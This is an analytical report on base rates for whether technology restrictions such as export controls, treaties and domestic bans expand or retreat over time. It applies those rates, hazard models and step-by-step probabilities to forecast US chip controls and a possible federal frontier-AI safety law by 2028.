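Ragusa (2010), in *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”*, estimated that the risk of repeal for landmark American laws rises for about ten years after enactment and then falls steadily. According to the political science site Good Authority, the data cover laws from 1951 to 2006 and count the removal of one major provision as a repeal. An assessment made five years after enactment therefore comes before the years when repeal is most likely. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* counts 89 major repeals by Congress between 1877 and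 2012, or about two every three years. Calculating a repeal rate would also require the number of major laws that Congress could have repealed.

### How long sanctions last

Economic sanctions are closer to export controls, since governments use both to restrict trade for political ends. *Easier In Than Out* (Attia and Grauvogel, 2019) examined 292 sanctions cases that the United States, the European Union, the United Nations and regional organisations had in place in or after 1990. About 85% of these had been lifted by 2018. *International Sanctions Termination, 1990–2018* (2023) describes a larger dataset by the same researchers, in which just over 73% of 399 cases had been lifted.

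American sanctions lasted eight years on average and European ones six. Only 5% of American decisions included an expiry date. In more than 43% of all cases, governments lifted sanctions gradually, so an observer partway through would have recorded a partial retreat. In the larger dataset, sanctions ended sooner when governments had stated clearly what would end them, and lasted longer when governments changed their goals.

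In *Why terminating sanctions is more difficult than initiating them*, Vlasova nevertheless calls the lifting of sanctions rare. Both descriptions can be true. If sanctions last six years on average, only about one in six ends in a typical year, even if nearly all end eventually.

These figures probably overstate how often technology restrictions end. Sanctions usually have a specific goal, such as an election or the release of prisoners, and a little under half end with at least some compliance. Technology restrictions seldom have such a clear end point.

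Researchers know much less about how often sanctions widen. *How do international sanctions end?* (Grauvogel and Attia, 2020) points out that datasets tend to treat a sanction as a single event, which hides changes along the way. The largest dataset, described in *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025), has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 and does record different kinds of sanction. The Loop's *Today's sanctions aren't special. They're just keeping up* uses it to show that governments increasingly combine trade, financial, travel and other measures. In 1970, around 30% of country pairs with sanctions between them had more than two kinds at once, and the share has grown since. But this may be because new sanctions start out broader than old ones did, not because existing sanctions widen.

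A better source for counting expansions may be the Geneva Graduate Institute's database of UN targeted sanctions, which divides 23 sanctions regimes into 63 episodes. Comparing each episode with the one before it could show how often the UN widened its sanctions. Nothing similar exists for technology rules, so for now the only way to get a base rate is to code the histories of individual rules.

### Twelve restrictions at three dates

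The table codes twelve restrictions by the five outcomes, comparing each rule's original text with its text after five years, after ten years and in December 2026. Each restriction is the first binding limit on a particular activity and is at least five years old. A rule that is extended in time but not in scope counts as a stall. If some parts of a rule tightened and others loosened, the code is a judgement about its overall reach.

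| Restriction | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom embargo list | 1949 | Partial retreat | Partial retreat | Reversal |
| US encryption exports | Late 1940s | Stall | Stall | Reversal |
| Nuclear tests, by treaty | 1963 | Stall | Stall | Expansion |
| US recombinant DNA guidelines | 1976 | Reversal | Reversal | Reversal |
| Supercomputer exports | 1984 | Stall | Reversal | Reversal |
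| CFCs, by treaty | 1987 | Expansion | Expansion | Expansion |
| US ban on guns that metal detectors can't find | 1988 | Stall | Stall | Stall |
| US ban on assault weapons | 1994 | Stall | Lapse | Lapse |
| Human cloning in California | 1997 | Stall | Stall | Stall |
| US funding for gain-of-function research | 2014 | Reversal | Reversal | Expansion |
| US trials of inheritable changes to embryos | 2015 | Stall | Stall | Stall |
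| Chip sales to Chinese companies | 2019 | Expansion | Not yet due | Partial retreat |

The list excludes the American radiation standard and Germany's 2011 reactor moratorium, because reactors in both countries already needed licences. It also excludes voluntary halts, such as the 1974 pause in recombinant DNA experiments.

Seven of the twelve cases change category depending on when they are assessed. In 2024 the pause in gain-of-function funding seemed to be over, but the wider suspension of 2025 made it count as an expansion. The 1963 test-ban treaty allowed underground tests of any size and still looked like a stall ten years later. A treaty signed in 1974 then capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, but did not come into force until 1990. CoCom's list went from a partial retreat to a reversal when the members disbanded the committee.

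Some of the codes are debatable. There is little evidence for the 1989 supercomputer code because detailed records of the limits begin later. California's cloning ban became permanent in 2002, which some people would call an expansion.

The chip case is the hardest to classify, because the controls have widened in most respects since 2019 while officials have loosened the performance limit. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) estimates the performance gap between the best American chips and the best ones that companies may export to restricted countries. After the H200 decision of December 2025, the gap fell back to 3.54 times, its level under the 2022 rule. The label "partial retreat" is a compromise between what is, by this measure, a full reversal of the tightening since 2022 and the expansion of the other controls.

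### Turning the count into a probability

The simplest estimate would divide the number of expansions by the number of cases. With few cases this gives overconfident answers. If none of three restrictions had expanded, for example, it would put the chance of an expansion at zero. A common correction is to assume at the outset that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely (a "uniform prior"), and then update on the cases. If k restrictions out of n expanded, the expected rate is

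expected rate = (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the sample, one that expanded and one that didn't.

A restriction counts as expanded on a given date if it reaches further than its first version, even after a partial retreat. After five years, three of the twelve had expanded: CoCom's list, the CFC limits and the chip controls. The expected rate is (3 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2) = 29%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 49%. After ten years, two of eleven had expanded, which gives 23%, with an interval of 7% to 44%. On the latest date, four of twelve had expanded, which gives 36%, with an interval of 17% to 57%. Excluding partial retreats would lower the five-year estimate to 21%.

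Seven of the twelve cases had stalled after five years. This agrees with Freitas-Groff's finding that policies mostly stay as they were.

The restrictions on encryption, undetectable guns, cloning and embryo trials had little room to grow because they covered almost the whole activity from the start. Most people who ask whether a first restriction will expand have a narrow one in mind, so it makes sense to leave these four out. Of the remaining eight, four reach further today than they did at first. This gives an expected rate of (4 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 50%, with a 90% interval from about 25% to 75%. With so few cases, the data rule out only the most extreme views, that narrow restrictions almost always grow or almost never do.

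### Why expansions are easier to find

The twelve cases are here because people have written about them, and people write more about restrictions that grew or caused a fight, so the sample is not random. Suppose that 20% of first restrictions expand, but historians write about 80% of those that do and 20% of those that don't. Out of 100 restrictions, they would cover 16 that expanded and 16 that didn't, and a reader would conclude that half of all restrictions expand.

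The chip case shows how this bias gets into a table. The case starts with the Huawei restriction of 2019, which later rules built on. The government had restricted ZTE a year earlier but lifted that ban within three months. Counting each company separately would give one expansion and one reversal. If the case started instead with the first rule on whole classes of chips, in October 2022, it would drop out of the five-year count because that rule is only four years old. The five-year estimate would then be 3 ÷ 13 = 23%.

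Collections of technologies that people chose not to develop have a different bias. By design, they include only examples of restraint, so they can't show how often restraint happens. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines) and eleven plausible cases that it hasn't yet investigated, including airships and fracking. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody gave up a valuable technology because of possible harm to others.

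Such collections are better for studying mechanisms. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* observes that regulators get more blame for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful, as with the officials who licensed exports to the Soviet Union. In most of the twelve cases, though, this incentive wasn't enough to make the restriction grow. AI Impacts also has some doubts about its own examples, because it is often unclear who would have profited from the technology and so been tempted to pursue it.

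Cases of restraint are also easy to overlook. States started or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but the weapons that exist get nearly all the attention. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) cites John F. Kennedy's warning that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them. The study, written for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models. That is sensible for a policy debate, but it makes the cases a poor basis for estimating how often restrictions expand.

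The twelve cases are also not independent. The end of the Cold War helped to end CoCom and to loosen the limits on supercomputers and encryption, and the Clinton administration loosened both limits under pressure from the same industry. Counting these as three separate reversals partly counts one event three times. If the twelve cases contain only as much information as six independent ones, the interval for the five-year estimate widens from 11–49% to roughly 9–59%.

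### Choosing the reference class

The estimate also depends on which past cases a new restriction resembles. The table shows five-year results for several reference classes. The last row uses the AI rules as coded in December 2026, except New York's, which it was too early to code.

| Reference class | Expanded | Expected rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve restrictions | 3 of 12 | 29% | 11–49% |
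| Narrow at the start | 3 of 8 | 40% | 17–66% |
| Export controls | 2 of 4 | 50% | 19–81% |
| Treaties | 1 of 2 | 50% | 14–86% |
| Domestic rules | 0 of 6 | 13% | 1–35% |
| Domestic rules that were narrow at the start | 0 of 3 | 20% | 1–53% |
| AI rules, all under five years old | 2 of 6 | 38% | 13–66% |

The estimate is 13% for domestic rules and 50% for export controls. It is reasonable to expect some difference, because a rival government keeps looking for ways around an export control, which gives officials new gaps to close. The foreign companies that lose from the control also have no vote in the country that imposes it, while a domestic safety rule mostly restricts people who can vote, sue and lobby.

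Business incentives could make domestic rules more likely to expand than export controls, since established companies may want those rules extended to their rivals. The six domestic cases are a poor test of this because they concern guns and biology, where no large company stood to gain by binding its competitors. Chance could also explain why both expansions were export controls. If two expansions fell at random among these ten cases, that would happen about 13% of the time.

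The estimated chance of expansion for domestic rules rises from 13% to 20% when the class is limited to three narrow rules, even though none of the three had expanded after five years. The estimate rises because the uniform prior pulls it closer to 50% when there is less evidence. The higher figure doesn't mean that narrow domestic rules expand more often.

The row for AI rules is weak evidence, even though it looks the most relevant. Three of its six cases come from a single EU law, and AI rules have had less time to expand or shrink than the others in the table.

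For a narrow domestic law such as SB 53, a reasonable starting estimate is a 20% to 40% chance that it will reach further five years after taking effect than it did at first. The lower figure comes from the three narrow domestic rules and the higher from all eight narrow restrictions, which are the best comparisons. Shipan and Volden's results suggest a figure towards the upper end for California because it has a full-time legislature.

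This kind of base rate is much less useful for the chip controls, because they expanded beyond their first version years ago. The remaining uncertainty is how often the government will tighten or loosen them, and estimating that requires a rate of changes per year instead of a share of cases.

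## Forecasting the next steps in AI regulation

A rate of changes per year is useful only if people agree on what counts as a change. The forecast "Chip controls will tighten" is too vague. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, and in May it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, so people who had predicted tighter controls and people who had predicted looser ones could both have claimed to be right.

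### Questions that events can settle

A usable forecasting question specifies the jurisdiction, the legal instrument, the duty, the date and the source used to settle it. For example, "America will regulate AI safety" might become "Will a US federal statute enacted by December 31, 2028 require developers of frontier models to test them, report incidents or undergo audits, according to the text on Congress.gov?"

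Forecasting platforms, which combine many people's estimates, have had to work out such wording. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a question about 2025, could resolve "yes" only if Congress passed a bill with binding requirements specific to AI and either the president signed it or Congress overrode his veto. Executive orders, agency rules under existing laws, research funding and general privacy laws did not count. The background text also addressed a borderline case, the Take It Down Act, which Congress had just passed. It explained that the act covers the publication of AI-generated images and does not directly regulate AI systems.

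Less careful wording can combine very different events. A 2026 contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten has one question about a "federal statute or executive order." The White House issued an order on AI innovation and security on June 1, 2026. The next day, OpenAI published the plan for a federal law that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines. A question that accepts orders could resolve "yes" without a vote in Congress, although a later president can revoke an order in a day.

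It is also easy to mistake passage by one chamber for enactment. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that the House had again passed the Remote Access Security Act, which faced opposition from industry groups and foreign governments. In November the Commerce Department used its existing powers to restrict remote access to chips, so anyone following only the bill would have missed the restriction.

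Forecasters need to check which duties a question counts as carefully as which legal instruments it counts. Polymarket's betting question *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027* resolves yes only if a law bans certain AI systems, limits how companies train or use them, or requires human oversight. A federal copy of California's SB 53 would probably not count, because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A similar question on the rival exchange Kalshi, reproduced by Solflare as *Will AI regulation become law in 2026*, also counts limits on Americans' use of language models from other countries.

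Around June 3, 2026, ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027* listed the Polymarket question at 9%, and its *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026* listed the Kalshi question at 17%. The questions' different rules may explain part of the gap. Thin trading may explain the rest, since people had bet only about $7,100 on the Kalshi question in total and $31 in the previous day.

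A forecasting question can also give a misleading result because of its deadline or the bill number it uses. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021, so a question with a deadline of December 31 would have missed the law by a day. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) refers to the bill by its current number, H.R. 9925. If its sponsors have to reintroduce the same text in January, it will get a new number, and a question tied to the old one will resolve "no" even if the text becomes law.

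### Rates of tightening and loosening

For events that keep recurring, such as changes to the chip controls, the simplest model assumes that they arrive at random at a constant average rate, the hazard rate. The chance that none happens in t years is exp(−rate × t), so

chance of at least one event = 1 − exp(−rate × t)

The rule of October 7, 2022 started the chip controls, so it doesn't count as a tightening of them. Of the main moves since then, six tightened the controls in the 4.1 years to November 16, 2026. That is a rate of 6 ÷ 4.1 = 1.46 a year, which gives a 1 − exp(−1.46) = 77% chance of at least one tightening in the next year. (Ending the count on the day of a tightening flatters the rate slightly. Extending it to early December gives 76%.)

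The rate of loosening should be estimated separately. There were three loosenings in 4.1 years, or 0.73 a year, which implies a 52% chance of at least one within a year. The most recent was the January 2026 decision on Nvidia's H200, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) interprets as a sign of a broader willingness to replace strict exclusion with "managed access".

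If the two kinds of event are independent, there is a 40% chance that both happen within the year and an 11% chance that neither does. The chance that the next move is a tightening is 1.46 ÷ (1.46 + 0.73), or two in three.

These numbers look more precise than they are, because they depend on how one counts.

| Which tightenings count | Number | Chance of at least one within a year |
|---|---|---|
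| All six | 6 | 77% |
| All except the AI Diffusion Rule, which never came into operation | 5 | 70% |
| The three rules of December 2024 and January 2025 as a single event | 4 | 62% |
| All six and the three broader measures that officials introduced and eased in 2025 | 9 | 89% |

The tightenings are also more clustered than the model assumes, with four of the six falling between December 2024 and April 2025. The model implies that about three years in four should contain a tightening. Every calendar year from 2023 to 2026 did, but if each year starts on October 7, the anniversary of the first rule, only two of the four complete years did. Commerce published its second rule ten days after the first anniversary, too late to count in the first of those years.

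The rates also changed with the president. The last 2.3 years of the Biden administration had four tightenings and no loosenings, while the first 1.8 years of Trump's second term had two tightenings and three loosenings. Trump's record alone would give a 67% chance of a tightening within a year and an 81% chance of a loosening, so a loosening becomes more likely than a tightening. The author's estimates for the year to December 2027 lie between the two sets of figures, at 70% for a tightening and 60% for a loosening.

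A crisis changes the rates of both tightening and loosening, in a direction that depends on the type of crisis. A security crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, might triple the tightening rate for six months and cut the loosening rate to a third. A supply crisis, in which China cuts off rare earth metals as it did in 2025, might do the opposite. These multipliers are the author's assumptions, applied to the rates for the whole period.

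| Situation | Tightening within a year | Loosening within a year |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 77% | 52% |
| Security crisis | 95% | 39% |
| Supply crisis | 62% | 77% |

The model gives every change equal weight. A letter about one chip and a rule for data centres worldwide each count as one tightening, so a forecaster who cares about the size of a change needs a separate question for that.

### Why a rate does not work for statutes

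The Commerce Department can rewrite an export rule in any week, and it has done so often enough for forecasters to estimate how often it does. Congress has never enacted safety duties for frontier AI developers, so a forecast based only on that record would always be 0%.

The chance also changes over time. Unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends, many large laws pass just before a deadline, and an election can suddenly change a bill's prospects. A first law would also change the chance of a second, either lowering it by satisfying the public or raising it by creating an agency that can handle more duties.

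The small-sample correction used for the twelve historical restrictions gives a rough starting point. Neither of the two Congresses since ChatGPT's release has enacted such duties so far, so the expected rate is (0 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 25% per Congress. Counting from 2019 adds two more Congresses without a law and lowers the rate to 17%. Neither estimate accounts for who will control the next Congress or what they want.

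### A federal law on frontier developers by the end of 2028

A better way to forecast a statute is to divide the path to enactment into steps and estimate each one. The question here is whether the United States will enact, by December 31, 2028, a statute that places at least one enforceable safety duty on developers of frontier models. A duty to report incidents would be enough, even if it took effect after that date. Executive orders, chip export limits and deepfake laws would not count.

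**Enactment rates.** *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (John Nay, 2017) reports that Congress enacted 2,513 of the nearly 70,000 bills introduced from 2001 to 2015, or 3.6%. That rate is too low as an estimate of the chance that at least one qualifying AI bill passes, because many sponsors never expect their bills to pass and any of dozens of AI bills could qualify. But treating 20 bills as independent would give 1 − 0.964^20 = 52%, which is too high because they all face the same Senate and president.

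Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks selected federal AI bills, listed only the Take It Down Act as enacted by August 2026.

For forecasting AI regulation, the majority party's priorities are a closer comparison than ordinary bills. In *The Limits of Party* (2020), the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee found that majority parties since 1985 had failed outright on roughly half of their priorities. AI safety now seems to be a priority of this kind. The letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office names it as one of three priorities on which Democrats have a "two-year audition". Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to establish guardrails quickly in the next Congress.

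**Control of Congress.** *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but will be four to six votes short of overcoming a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto would also require votes from about 35 House Republicans if every member voted.

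**Must-pass bills.** Sponsors can avoid some of these obstacles by adding their text to a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass, such as the annual defence bill. That bill included the supercomputer notification rules in 1997 and the export control law in 2018, and Congress will probably pass two more between January 2027 and the end of 2028. Presidents are reluctant to veto it, and Congress overrode a veto of it in January 2021. However, committee leaders can refuse to accept unrelated text, and a contested AI provision could endanger the whole bill.

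**The preemption bargain.** Stan reported that the Senate draft of September 2026 paired federal duties with an override of state laws. But each side can protect part of what it has by waiting, because if Congress does nothing, the laws of California and New York stay in force and developers still face no federal safety duties.

A **serious incident** is harm that investigators trace to a frontier model and that leads the national news for weeks, such as a cyberattack that closes hospitals. The author estimates a 40% chance of one by mid-2028, which corresponds to a rate of about one every three years. An incident would probably help at every step toward a law, but it would not guarantee one. The alarm of September 2026, for example, did not produce an agreement in the Senate.

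The percentages for the steps below are the author's own estimates. Each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | No serious incident (60%) | Serious incident (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators agree on a text with a binding duty | 50% | 75% |
| Both chambers pass it | 65% | 80% |
| The president signs it or Congress overrides a veto | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of a law | 23% | 48% |

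The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 33%. The next table shows how this answer changes when one input moves by 15 percentage points in both columns.

| Input | 15 points lower | 15 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 29% | 37% |
| Agreement on a text | 25% | 41% |
| Passage by both chambers | 26% | 40% |
| Signature or override | 26% | 39% |
| All four at once | 14% | 65% |

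No single change of that size moves the answer by more than about eight points, but a larger change in the assumption about the president does. If Trump would veto any binding duty, and the chance of an override is 10% without an incident and 30% after one, the answer falls to 9%. The 70% in the first table is based on the assumption that negotiators would mostly agree on texts the White House could accept, probably because they included preemption.

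Control of Congress mainly affects the chance of an agreement. If Republicans had kept both chambers and that chance were 30% without an incident and 55% with one, the answer would be 22%. A change of majority changes the answer less than one might expect, because either party would need the other's votes in the Senate.

Dividing a forecast into steps can make it too low, because every extra step lowers the product and people tend to forget that a bill that fails in 2027 can return in 2028. The estimates above are meant to cover repeated attempts. The result, 33%, is a little above the 25% from counting Congresses, which seems right for a Congress whose leaders want to act.

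### The record of earlier forecasts

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For several questions, the score is the average. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

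The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered chips, cloud access and model weights over the last eight months of 2025. To count, a new control had to apply broadly rather than to a single country or organisation. Changes reported in the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* imply that the crowd's forecast was about 56% on July 31. No qualifying control appeared, so that forecast scored (0.56 − 0)² = 0.31, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. By the close the crowd's forecast had fallen to 5%, mostly because time was running out, and it scored 0.0025.

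The hazard model would have done hardly any better. By the end of July 2025 there had been five tightenings in 2.8 years, which gives a 53% chance of another in the remaining five months and a score of 0.28. One problem was that the question excluded tightenings aimed at China, and many are. By a rough count, only three of the five reached well beyond one country, and using those three gives a 36% chance and a score of 0.13. The rate therefore has to be calculated from events that would have counted under the question's rules. A rule of roughly the kind the crowd expected did not appear until November 2026.

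The crowd was right about federal legislation. Its final forecast for the 2025 question was 1%, and Congress passed nothing that qualified. Polymarket bettors have been less steady about 2026, lowering the probability from 28% in mid-May to 9% in early June. If no qualifying law is enacted by the end of the year, those forecasts will score 0.08 and 0.008. Polymarket's 2025 version of the question ended at 0%, according to Orrery, a site that tracks the market.

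A low Brier score on such questions is not necessarily impressive, because a person who gave every bill in Nay's data a 3.6% chance would have scored about 0.035 without reading any of them. Nay's statistical models therefore had to separate likely bills from unlikely ones. When a bill was introduced, facts about its sponsors, such as whether they belonged to the majority party, predicted the outcome better than its wording did. The latest version of the text became more informative later, and combining both kinds of information always worked best. For AI bills, the practical lesson is to look first at the sponsors and to give the wording more weight once committees have begun to amend it.

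An unclear question can make a score meaningless. Forecasters gave a 75% chance of "yes" on the Metaculus question *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, which covered the period before 2026. The AI Diffusion Rule included a control on model weights, so the right answer would depend on whether "enact" includes a rule that never operated and whether weights are software. The forecast would score 0.06 if the answer were "yes" and 0.56 if it were "no".

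Experts often avoid the problem by giving neither a number nor a date. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a low perceived likelihood of comprehensive federal measures within five to ten years. That is compatible with a 33% chance of a single binding duty by 2028, since a law that only required reporting would not be comprehensive.

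Haydn Belfield's prediction about chips is easier to check against events. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, dated September 2024 and published online in July 2025, Belfield (2024) expected the US and its allies to strengthen chip controls incrementally over the coming years. Since September 2024 there have been five main tightenings and three loosenings. The controls now cover more activities, but officials also license a chip that they would have refused in 2024. Belfield suggested a chip registry, audits and location checks as possible additions, but none has become a general requirement. Belfield also thought American reporting duties could develop into a requirement for approval before training, but Trump revoked those duties in January 2025.

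In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno wrote that the "yard" of controlled technology would likely grow further under Trump. They quoted a former Biden official who had fought every day to limit its size against pressure from the Defense Department and other agencies. They already knew that the government had loosened controls on the H20 in August 2025. The next main move loosened controls on the H200, so their prediction looked doubtful in the spring of 2026. It looks better now because, as American Action Forum notes, controls have spread to cloud computing and to foreign access to Anthropic's models. This fits their view that restrictions move from products to whatever makes the products useful.

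Neither prediction can receive a Brier score, because neither came with a probability. If "likely" means 70%, a prediction that the restrictions would likely expand scores 0.09 if they did and 0.49 if they didn't. Whether they expanded depends on whether one looks at the range of controlled activities or the performance limit for chips.

The Council on Foreign Relations correctly expected bipartisan pressure against the loosening to intensify during 2026. But the permission to license the H200 remained in place despite the year's hearings and bills, so predicting the political pressure was not enough to predict whether the rule would change.

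### Signs that should change a forecast

A sign is useful to the extent that it appears more often when the predicted event is coming than when it isn't. If a federal law has a 33% chance of passing, the odds are about 1 to 2. If a committee vote is twice as likely when a law later passes as when none does, seeing that vote doubles the odds to 1 to 1 and raises the forecast to 50%. A sign that is equally likely either way should not change the forecast.

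| Sign | Mechanism | Change in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Several Republicans vote for binding duties in a Senate committee | Supplies votes against a filibuster | Federal law more likely |
| The White House endorses a particular text | Removes the threat of a veto | Federal law much more likely |
| Either chamber puts frontier duties in its version of the defence bill | Gives the text a vehicle | Federal law more likely |
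| More states pass frontier laws | Gives companies more reason to trade duties for preemption | Federal law more likely |
| Courts block the laws of California or New York | Removes something that Democrats could trade | Federal law less likely |
| Nearly all frontier developers join a voluntary testing scheme | Reduces demand for regulation | Federal law less likely |
| Investigators confirm that restricted chips reached China | Exposes a loophole | Chip tightening more likely |
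| China restricts exports that American industry needs | Makes chip permissions useful in a trade | Chip loosening more likely |
| European technical standards are still missing in mid-2027 | Leaves companies unable to show compliance | Another delay to the EU's high-risk duties more likely |

Actions that carry a risk for whoever takes them deserve more weight than statements. In September 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, the main Senate talks had stalled. Demanding a vote doesn't commit anyone else to anything, whereas a committee vote shows which members will accept blame for supporting a specific legal requirement. A veto threat is weaker evidence than it seems. The White House threatened to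 veto the 1997 defence bill over its supercomputer rules, then backed down.

New committees are an ambiguous sign of whether Congress will pass AI laws. Hickenlooper has suggested a select committee, and *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen wants a joint committee of both chambers. A committee could give staff experience that makes later laws easier to write, but it could also let leaders show activity without passing anything. Its reporting deadline, and whether it can send bills to the floor, would indicate which outcome is more likely.

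Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on November 29 that Washington would tighten its chip controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also reports that the Republican representative Michael McCaul expects support from both parties for chip legislation in the next Congress. A prosecution with serial numbers and shipping records would meet Hassett's condition far better than another estimate from trade data.

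The licensing deadline of February 17, 2027 will be an early test of the remote-access rule. If Commerce postpones the date or approves most applications, the loosening rate should rise. If it refuses them, Chinese companies will have more reason to use data centres inside the United States, and a new rule to close that gap will become more likely.
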